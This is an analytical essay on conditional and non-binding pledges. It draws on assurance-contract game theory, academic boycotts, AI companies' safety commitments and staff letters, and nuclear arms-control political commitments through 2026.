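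Companies in a race care more about which others join than how many, so they tend to make their promises depend on named rivals. States often do the same in arms control, each holding back for as long as the other does. Such a condition covers exactly the parties whose absence would make restraint pointless, but it gives each of them a veto. It can also release a signatory from its promise. Under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for example, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first.

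A promise can also start or end with an outside event, such as a new law. Companies meant their commitments to the Biden administration to last only until regulations replaced them, so legislators who had made no promises themselves could decide when those commitments ended.

### How an assurance contract works

An assurance contract is an agreement to contribute to a shared goal only if enough other people do too. If too few agree, nobody owes anything. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

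Suppose ten researchers work on a project they would all like to stop, and it will stop if six of them refuse to continue. Each person who refuses loses pay and goodwill worth 2. Stopping the project is worth 5 to each of the ten, including those who kept working. Someone who refuses alone loses 2 and stops nothing, so all ten may keep working on a project they want to stop.

Suppose someone offers them a pledge that binds nobody until six have signed. If only four sign, they keep working and lose nothing. If six sign, the project stops and each signatory gains 3 (5 − 2). Signing is safe because the worst possible result is 0.

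Safe doesn't always mean best, as the results for one of the ten show.

| How many of the other nine sign | Result if she signs | Result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 3 | 0 |
| Six or more | 3 | 5 |

Her signature makes the difference only if exactly five others sign. If six or more do, she would rather leave the burden to them. If she thinks each of the other nine has a 50% chance of signing, signing is better than staying out by about 0.2 on average. If she puts each person's chance at 70%, staying out is better by about 0.9. Confidence that a pledge will succeed can therefore be a reason not to join it.

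The same problem returns after the pledge takes effect. With exactly six signatories, each is needed, so anyone who leaves restarts the project and drops from 3 to 0. With seven, any one of them gains 2 by leaving, because the other six keep the project stopped. As in an ordinary pledge, only the consequences of a breach then keep any of the seven from leaving. If two leave at once, each counting on the other to stay, the project restarts and the remaining five end up at −2.

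The drafters of a pledge to refuse work on a project could require all ten researchers to sign before it takes effect, so that nobody could leave the refusing to the others. But then a single researcher who liked the project could keep it going by not signing. The drafters could also have the pledge lapse if fewer than six signatories remain. That would protect the last five from refusing in vain, but once only six remained, one more departure would end the pledge.

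### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that many people will contribute if others do, but a sizeable minority won't. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. A token put into the group's project paid 0.4 to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 but produced 1.6 for the group. Participants stated how much they would give for each average amount the others might give.

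In one experiment on group contributions, half of the participants gave more when the others gave more, although most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% increased their contributions up to a point, then cut them as the others gave more. In a group of ten researchers who behaved like these participants, roughly five would join if the others did and three never would, so a pledge that required six might or might not take effect. The comparison is loose, because the experiment had no threshold and no one's contribution could decide the outcome.

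Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, paid a bonus to every member of a group if enough members gave up their own money. Some groups got a money-back guarantee, which returned the contributions if the group fell short. In other groups, everyone had to pay if enough members volunteered. The second rule, which stopped people from taking the bonus without paying, helped much more than the guarantee. An assurance contract offers only the guarantee, so it removes the fear of acting alone but not the temptation to let others do the work.

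### Free Our Knowledge

A project called Free Our Knowledge brought assurance contracts to academia. The Taper's *Free our knowledge* (2018), a post on a University of Virginia library blog, described its original plan to have academics support only free, community-owned publishing once enough of them had pledged. Researchers could later propose their own campaigns. Smout's *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023) presents one that began at a 2021 event called Brainhack. Neuroscientists who sign it promise to share their research code once support reaches a level that the signatories set.

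The site can hide signatories' names until a campaign reaches its threshold and then publish them. Signatories don't risk annoying their employers over a campaign that fails, and outsiders can learn who is bound by one that succeeds, which they couldn't if signatures stayed anonymous. But while the names are hidden, a hesitant researcher can't see whether anyone she respects has joined, and seeing such a name might persuade her to sign.

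The project's main campaign asks cognitive scientists to publish one article in a "diamond" journal, which charges neither readers nor authors. The pledge takes effect at 500 signatures, and signatories then have five years to publish the article. Mihaela Cimpian, one of the founders, explained in an interview for *Pledging to sustainable open access in the field of cognitive sciences* (Trentacosti, 2024) that the pledge would never take effect if the threshold were too high, and researchers wouldn't sign if it were too low. In June 2024 the campaign had 138 of the 500 signatures it needed.

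Laurens Kemp, who chairs the committee behind the campaign, had asked for $10,000 to pay a student to promote it, but the appeal raised nothing. In *Free Our Knowledge*, Kemp estimated the chance of reaching 500 within a year at about 80% with the student and 50% without.

Free Our Knowledge doesn't seem to have published how many of its campaigns reached their thresholds, but its own account of a change in strategy is not encouraging. It had invited researchers to start any campaign they liked, and according to Free Our Knowledge's *Committee*, success depended on the efforts of uncoordinated individuals. The project now promotes only the diamond campaign. Setting a threshold doesn't recruit anyone, and a conditional pledge probably needs more recruiting than an ordinary one, because if the threshold is 500, the first 499 signatures achieve nothing by themselves.

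A pledge that depends on others joining has no effect until it reaches its threshold. Until then, nobody can break it, so it counts as fully kept even while signatories go on doing what they object to with a clear conscience. The Taper's blogger found it sad that academics felt they had to make leaving an "awful system" conditional on enough others leaving too, but admitted that it made sense because careers depend so much on prestige. Tal Yarkoni stopped sending papers to Elsevier without waiting for others, but someone like him might have signed a conditional pledge instead and waited for years.

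Conditional pledges may also screen out fewer people. An unconditional boycott mostly attracts people willing to act alone, some of whom would have done so anyway. A conditional pledge can also attract people who would change their conduct only if others did too, and these are the people a pledge can influence.

Organisers can limit the waiting by setting a deadline, as Kickstarter does, after which signatories are free to try something else. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed also paying signatories if the threshold isn't reached. In the ten-researcher example, a payment of 1 would make signing better than staying out whenever four or fewer others signed. But somebody would have to fund the payments, and Free Our Knowledge couldn't raise enough money for a student assistant.

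The diamond campaign does improve on earlier boycotts in one way. The Taper's *New OA Pledge* (2020) points out that boycotts like the one against Elsevier achieve at most half of the move academics need to make, because people agree to leave the old journals without agreeing on where to go. Signatories of the diamond pledge promise to publish somewhere, so they would bring papers and some prestige to the alternatives.

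If the campaign reaches 500 signatories, the pledge will no longer depend on others joining and will have the same weaknesses as any ordinary pledge. Cimpian said that signatories who don't publish their article will face no personal consequences, although their names will be public. No signatory will be needed in the way that each of six researchers was, so if one breaks the promise, the other 499 will hardly notice.

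### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018, a group of AI researchers got a quick result from a promise with a different condition. That February, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a top South Korean university, opened a defence AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, privately asked KAIST for assurances and was still waiting more than a month later.

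Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reproduces the letter that Walsh then organised. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. The boycott would last "until such time as the President of KAIST provides assurances" that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

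KAIST replied within hours of the announcement, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing such weapons and pledged that it would not research them. On 9 April, five days after the letter appeared, the 56 signatories ended the boycott.

The signatories committed at once, without waiting for others, and made only the end of their promise conditional. That gave KAIST something specific to do and the signatories a definite day to stop, so the boycott had no time to lapse. The promise was also easy to keep, because most signatories could avoid one university for five days without changing any plans and could still work with every other university.

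The reply came within hours of the public boycott, after a month of silence, which suggests that the boycott produced the statement. It is much less certain that the boycott changed any research, because Shin maintained that KAIST had never intended to build these weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) describes the researchers as restoring academic contacts in return for public assurances about the centre's activities. In their letter, the signatories had asked only for such assurances, not for an inspection or a yearly report. They gave up their leverage in exchange for another promise that no court enforces, and the letter didn't provide for the boycott to resume if KAIST broke that promise.

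### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, includes a promise that depends on a competitor's progress. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

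An advantage of pledging to join a rival is that the rival doesn't have to promise anything. Two companies that each fear losing a race may both cut corners, but the race between them ends if one joins the other. With more than two companies, the benefit is smaller because the others keep racing.

OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition had been met. It would have to decide that a competitor had sound values and a better than 50% chance of success, and nobody can observe either of these. OpenAI would also gain the most from breaking the promise at the moment it applied. With AGI perhaps two years away, its investors and staff would have to give up what they had been working for. The company doesn't seem to have ever announced that a rival met the condition, and an outsider couldn't show that one had.

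### Letters by the staff of rival companies

The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" in early 2026 accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

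People deciding whether to refuse work as a group need to know where the others stand. But the letter didn't set a number of signers needed for the pledge to take effect, or say what signers would do. An engineer at Google could learn from it that hundreds of people at OpenAI shared her views, but not whether any of them would refuse an assignment if their employer accepted the Pentagon's terms. Both companies later made agreements with the Pentagon.

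In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors were gone. The letter didn't set a minimum number of signatures for the pledge to take effect, but with over 90% of the staff signed on, nobody who signed could expect to leave alone. Microsoft had also offered all of them jobs, which were about as good as the ones they threatened to give up.

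The employees wanted their chief executive back, and a planned sale of their shares was in doubt without him. The episode therefore shows that the staff of an AI company can credibly threaten to stop work together when money and conviction both favor it. Refusing profitable work on safety grounds would be a harder test.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, observes that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

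Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in figures quoted by thezvi.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among the people who matter most to the companies, because the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

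Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." In the example, he was asking a company to accept the −2. That is a lot to ask for nothing in return, and experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. But Sinofsky had a point, and the signatories didn't answer it. A promise to slow down if named competitors did would have shown that they meant it without exposing them to that risk.

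There may be legal reasons why they didn't. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust problems like those the banks' climate alliance faced. A promise with specific terms would also have attracted fewer people. thezvi argues that the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let employees sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed yet. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers the danger extreme, complained that it understated what many signatories believed.

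Neither staff letter of 2026 contains a pledge like the one in the ten-researcher example, where employees promise to stop a kind of work once enough colleagues have promised the same. Such a pledge might take effect when a third of the research staff at each of three companies had signed, with a trusted organisation holding the names until then. Employees who believe that only coordination can slow the race would risk little by signing.

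### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan for slowing AI development (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, governments would coordinate with authoritarian states, a step Amodei expected to be much harder.

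Anthropic let in evaluators on its own but put off the other steps until other companies join. This makes sense because a company that slows its research alone may fall behind its competitors, while letting in evaluators alone only takes some privacy and staff time.

Altman replied that the evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Neither promise is conditional, so Anthropic would still have to keep its evaluators if OpenAI abandoned its own. But because Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed, both companies committed within days, which is what an assurance contract is meant to achieve.

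In a follow-up essay, discussed in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei recalls that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, the method suits practices that are worth adopting for the talent they attract. Using evaluators may well be one of these, but delaying a model's release for a long time probably isn't.

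Altman said more information would follow soon. It is unclear whether evaluators had started work inside either company by late 2026. It also matters whom they may tell if they find a breach, since evaluators with the same access and confidentiality agreements as employees might be unable to report it to the public.

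## Non-binding promises between states in arms control

Governments that promise each other to limit their weapons often cannot force each other to keep those promises, just as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can force the other to keep its promise about outside evaluators. A political commitment is a promise between states that is deliberately not legally binding. Two of the best-known political commitments on nuclear weapons collapsed within three years, while part of another has outlasted the Soviet Union, which helped make it.

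### Why governments avoid treaties

Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that treaties make promises more believable by staking a country's reputation on them. Informal agreements have a vaguer status, and Lipson argues that governments choose them for that reason. They are quick and quiet, they avoid ratification, and a government can change or renounce them more easily. They can still deal with the gravest matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and President Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years. These explanations for choosing informal agreements are plausible, but Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of them.

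Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements made by the United States, some through freedom of information requests, for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. The number of treaties that presidents sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to about five under Barack Obama. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When a congressional committee asked why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

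A US president can make a non-binding promise on almost any subject without asking Congress. Until September 2023, no law required the government to report or publish such promises. Internal review can also be very light. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department might simply reply to an email by asking the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

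These advantages make the promise less credible. Unlike an official's word alone, a Senate vote shows a foreign government how much support a promise has outside the president's office. When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a non-binding deal to cut nuclear weapons, Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to secure a firm US commitment. They signed it in May 2002, five months after Bush announced that the United States would leave another arms treaty. The new treaty had no inspection rules of its own, and either side could leave on three months' notice.

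Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) helps explain how a treaty can be so weak. It separates an agreement's legal form from its depth (how much it demands, in Downs and colleagues' sense) and its structure (its arrangements for monitoring and penalties). The Iran deal was non-binding, at least in the American view, but it demanded a lot and included thorough inspections. Bush and Putin's treaty was binding, which would have made it the stronger promise if only legal form mattered, but it had almost no structure.

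Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often leave out features that would make their promises more believable, such as monitoring or a way to settle disputes. Part of the reason may be that each government wants to bind its partner while keeping its own freedom to act. A government that expects to need a way out of the agreement may accept a weaker promise from the other side in return.

### Six political commitments

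| Commitment | What states promised | Verification | Did others reciprocate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | To stop tests during talks on a ban | None agreed | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped | The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991–92 | To withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them | None | The Soviet Union replied in eight days, and Russia continued | The United States finished its withdrawals; Russia's record is disputed |
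| Test moratoria since the early 1990s | To set off no nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensors, but no inspections | All five official nuclear powers had stopped by 1996 | Under strain in late 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran to limit its nuclear programme, others to lift sanctions | International inspectors | Yes, until 2018 | The United States left, and the deal collapsed |
| Pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Not to destroy satellites in missile tests | Radar can track the debris | Nearly 40 states joined, but not Russia, China or India | No known breach by 2025 |
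| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | To restrict exports of large missiles and drones | None, though members share information | 35 members | Still operating, with looser treatment of drones |

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing began without any agreement on inspections, and scientists disagreed about whether distant instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and began on 1 September. Whether it broke its promise depends on whether "the Western powers" included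 France. It set off dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest in history, so its engineers must have been preparing while the promise was still in effect.

From 1960, American scientists secretly ran small experiments at the Los Alamos laboratory in which the nuclear energy released was less than that of a pound of ordinary explosive. They reinterpreted the moratorium, fairly reasonably, as not ruling out these experiments.

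The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 show why a government might prefer a quick, non-binding promise to a treaty. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was falling apart, with its short-range nuclear weapons spread over several republics that might soon be independent. In September President George H. W. Bush announced that he would bring home nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from bases abroad, and take similar weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same but did not make his promise conditional on the answer. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended them for Russia.

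American forces finished the withdrawal by the middle of 1992. Russia says it carried out most of its promises too, but no foreigner inspected its depots, and American officials have long accused it of keeping warheads it had promised to eliminate. Congress has since funded a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of Bush's promise in the 2030s. No regular meeting or document covers the initiatives, so that part of the promise could end with hardly any public notice.

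The Iran deal had the best inspections of the six and still failed. The State Department confirmed in a letter to Congressman Mike Pompeo that the deal was only a political commitment, though Iran insisted it was binding. President Trump abandoned it in May 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and European governments brought back United Nations sanctions.

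In April 2022, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, after a Russian test the previous November left more than 1,500 trackable fragments in orbit. Of the states that joined the pledge, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so most gave up nothing they were likely to do. Similarly, China has not joined the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct, whose 140 members promise to give notice of missile launches. In July 2026, China gave nearby countries only several hours' warning of a submarine missile test, and it later rejected a call by more than 40 states for 24 hours' notice, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

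Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime promise to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The rule made sense in 1987, when a drone with that capacity was practically a cruise missile. It later covered large surveillance drones too, and American manufacturers lost sales to Chinese ones. The first Trump administration decided in 2020 to apply a looser standard to slower drones, and the second announced in 2025 that it would treat large drones more like aircraft. The United States remains a member and has not rewritten the rule, but it now allows exports that it used to refuse.

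### Nuclear testing in late 2026

The treaty that would make the test ban permanent is 30 years old and still not in force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. But it takes effect only when 44 specified states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and only 35 have. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. Signing a treaty creates some legal duty not to undermine it, so the moratorium on testing isn't purely political, but in practice it depends on separate national promises.

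At the end of October 2025, Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence didn't settle which he meant.

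Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* notes that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. No official nuclear power has openly tested since the mid-1990s. The most recent open test was North Korea's in 2017. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty, warned that a test by one major power could start a "domino effect". Russia has said it would test if the United States did. In Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov calls for strict respect for the voluntary moratoria but says it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests.

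The United States would probably lose by starting a new round of nuclear tests. It has carried out more than 1,000, far more than China, and experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that rivals would use a new round to catch up. This fits the earlier condition that a pledge holds only if the expected loss from a breach exceeds the gain, because the rivals' own tests would cause the loss. Suppose an open test would be worth 3 to the United States, but rivals' tests in response would set it back 5, leaving it 2 worse off. Now suppose a small hidden test is worth 1 and rivals have a 10% chance of detecting it. The expected loss is then 0.5 (0.1 × 5), which is less than the gain, so the United States would expect to benefit from cheating.

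Both sides therefore worry about small tests that instruments might miss. An explosion in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one in tightly packed ground, and the signal can be lost among small earthquakes. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, reports that the United States imitated such a test in Nevada on 30 September 2026, using chemical explosives, to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is hiding tests this way. These allegations would be very hard to prove or disprove without an inspection.

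Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the explosion took place about 300 metres underground and involved no nuclear material. It did not break the moratorium, but almost a year after Trump's order, the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

### The New START limits without New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits.

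For the treaty's last three years, Russia treated the limits as a political commitment. Both countries said they were still observing them, even though Russia had ended inspections and data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The change in legal status evidently didn't lead either government to announce a build-up. This episode is weaker evidence of what they actually did, because each had lost its best way of checking the other.

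Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump let the treaty's expiry date pass. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes him as having said earlier, "If it expires, it expires." His administration wants an agreement that includes China, which has about 600 warheads and could have 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than Russia's and America's.

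Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If the deal existed, it was very informal, and neither side published terms. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current conditions.

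On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that three days before the summit, the American ambassador to NATO had said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible.

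Outsiders can't tell whether either country has since gone above 1,550 warheads. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile, and some American missiles that carry one warhead could carry three. Unofficial estimates give each side about 1,700 deployed warheads, but they don't show that either side has exceeded the old limit, because they don't follow the treaty's rule of counting every bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

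### Whether treaties last longer

If legal form explained how long commitments last, treaties should outlast political commitments. The table omits the anti-satellite pledge because it is too recent to provide much evidence.

| | Ended | Still standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitments | 1958–61 moratorium (under 3 years); Iran deal (under 3 years until the United States left) | Missile Technology Control Regime (39 years); nuclear initiatives (35 years, in part); test moratoria (30 years for all five powers) |
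| Treaties | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (30 years); Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (31 years); New START (15 years) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (56 years); Biological Weapons Convention (51 years) |

Treaties have a somewhat better record, because even those that ended lasted at least 15 years. But several political commitments have lasted longer than the ABM and INF treaties did, so a promise doesn't need legal force to survive for decades.

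The comparison has the same weakness as comparing people who sign pledges with people who don't, because governments choose the legal form. Bradley and colleagues observe that they often choose a non-binding one when their interests already agree or when they are unsure that they can deliver. A promise that matches existing interests would last in any form, and one that a government may be unable to keep might fail even if it were binding.

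The ABM Treaty's legal force also did little to stop the United States from leaving it in 2002. The treaty restricted missile defences, which George W. Bush wanted to build, so he gave the required six months' notice. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, also after giving six months' notice. Joining each treaty had required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but neither president asked for a vote before leaving.

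The INF Treaty had failed in another way before it ended. It banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and from 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested one, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections, once among the most intrusive anywhere, had ended on schedule in 2001, so inspectors could not check the accusation.

Legal form did affect how the promises ended. The six months' notice gave other governments time to object or prepare, whereas the Soviet Union gave about two days' warning in 1961. Bradley and colleagues also found that some officials choose binding agreements when they want the other side to take a promise seriously. One official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said a binding agreement "provides greater emphasis on the commitment". These officials may be right about the agreements they handle, most of which concern matters far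 less dramatic than a nuclear test.

### Interest, detection, meetings and domestic politics

Shared interest explains more of the record than legal form does. All the established nuclear powers gain something from a world without tests, and the United States gains the most because it already has the most data. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union had new weapons to try and was in a confrontation over Berlin. But it is easy to find a shared interest behind any promise that lasted, so the argument is circular unless someone identified the interest beforehand, as the experts who warned against new American tests did. Trump's order also shows that a president may see the national interest differently from the experts.

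Poor detection doesn't seem to have caused any of the failures. The Soviet Union announced its tests, and the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied. Sensors can deter secret cheating, but they can't stop a government that is willing to act openly. They also help sustain a promise that everyone wants to keep, because a government that can detect its rivals' explosions needn't test just in case its rivals have started testing.

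Routine meetings have a mixed record too. Negotiators met in Geneva throughout the first moratorium, and a joint commission supervised the Iran deal, but neither arrangement lasted. The nuclear initiatives had no meetings, yet much of what Bush promised is still in place. The strongest case for meetings is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members gather every year to discuss exports and update their lists. Even there, the meetings may matter less than the members' own export laws, which include the regime's rules. Officials apply those rules whenever they review a licence application, so no leader has to renew the promise.

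Domestic politics best explains the end of the Iran deal. Majorities in both houses of Congress had voted against approving it in 2015, and Trump campaigned against it. Obama couldn't get a treaty through the Senate, so his choice was between a fragile deal and none. The non-binding promise let him get around his opponents, but the same opposition ended the deal less than three years later.

Six famous cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations with any confidence, especially since famous cases tend to be dramatic. They do count against the simple views that only law makes states keep their word and that good inspections are enough.

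### What researchers can and can't borrow

Of the pressures that keep states to non-binding promises, retaliation applies least to researchers. If the United States tests a nuclear weapon, Russia can test one in reply, and the prospect discourages both. But if one signatory of the 2018 pledge starts building autonomous weapons, another can't punish them by doing the same, because that would only add to the harm both promised to avoid. Signatories can criticise a colleague or refuse to work with them, but someone who has just joined a weapons company may not need their cooperation.

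States can detect nuclear explosions in other countries from the shaking of the ground, but even with satellites and intelligence agencies, they can't see how many warheads are in a closed missile. Researchers have no satellites or intelligence agencies, and most breaches by individuals would be hard to detect, like extra warheads.

States bargain with a handful of others that they will have to deal with indefinitely, so they can't escape a damaged reputation as a researcher might by changing employers or fields. Secrecy and vagueness also attract governments to informal agreements, but are of little use in a promise made to the public.

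The missile regime offers a more useful example. A university could write its researchers' pledge into the forms it already uses to approve grants, so that an administrator would ask about forbidden work every time, even if no one remembered the pledge. The head of a laboratory could also copy Bush's first step in 1991 by publicly ending a kind of work and asking a named rival to follow. The rival might refuse, so this suits steps worth taking alone.

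Organisers can also set up ways to check compliance before a promise has legal force. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Floyd told Chernenko that the test-ban organisation in Vienna has built more than 90% of its planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Russia runs 32 of them and still sends in the data, three years after withdrawing its ratification. In late 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia rehearsing inspections that they cannot legally carry out until the test-ban treaty enters into force.

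## Changed circumstances and exit clauses

Two arms treaties included a procedure for withdrawal, and American presidents used it to leave them with six months' notice. Researchers' pledges rarely include such a procedure, so a signatory whose circumstances change has to decide alone whether the promise still holds, often while considering a tempting offer.

Suppose someone promises to drive a friend to the airport on Friday. If the airline cancels the flight, the promise has lost its point. If the car breaks down, the driver can't keep the promise. If somebody offers the driver a free concert ticket for that evening, keeping the promise now means missing the concert, but most people would say it still holds. People who want to drop a pledge often describe a more attractive option as though it had made the pledge pointless.

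### Release and the missing promisee

The person who receives a promise can normally release whoever made it. *Promises without release* (Pruss, 2015) explores a possible exception, in which a manager promises to fire an employee who is inexcusably late once more for a meeting with upper management. The promise would be pointless if the late employee could cancel it. A pledge to refuse weapons work may be similar. It is supposed to hold when a general or an employer asks for the work, so their permission can't release the signatory, even if she addressed the pledge partly to them.

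A researcher who wants to leave a pledge would need someone else to release her, and it is hard to say who. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people owe promissory duties only to those they have promised, but they owe everyone the duty not to harm. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, distinguishes two accounts of why breaking a promise is wrong: it violates the rules of a useful social practice, or it directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. If the second account is right, the promisees of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons are the people who relied on it, such as an engineer who turned down a job because famous colleagues had promised to do the same. Nobody has a list of these people, so a signatory can't ask them for release.

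From the day people sign it, a public pledge has a problem that Sidgwick described in the nineteenth century, in *Methods of Ethics*, when he discussed promises to people who have died or are out of reach. If circumstances have changed a great deal, he thought, most people would try to do what the promisee would have wanted. But he warned that this makes the duty very vague, because it is hard to infer from someone's wishes in one situation what they would have wanted in another.

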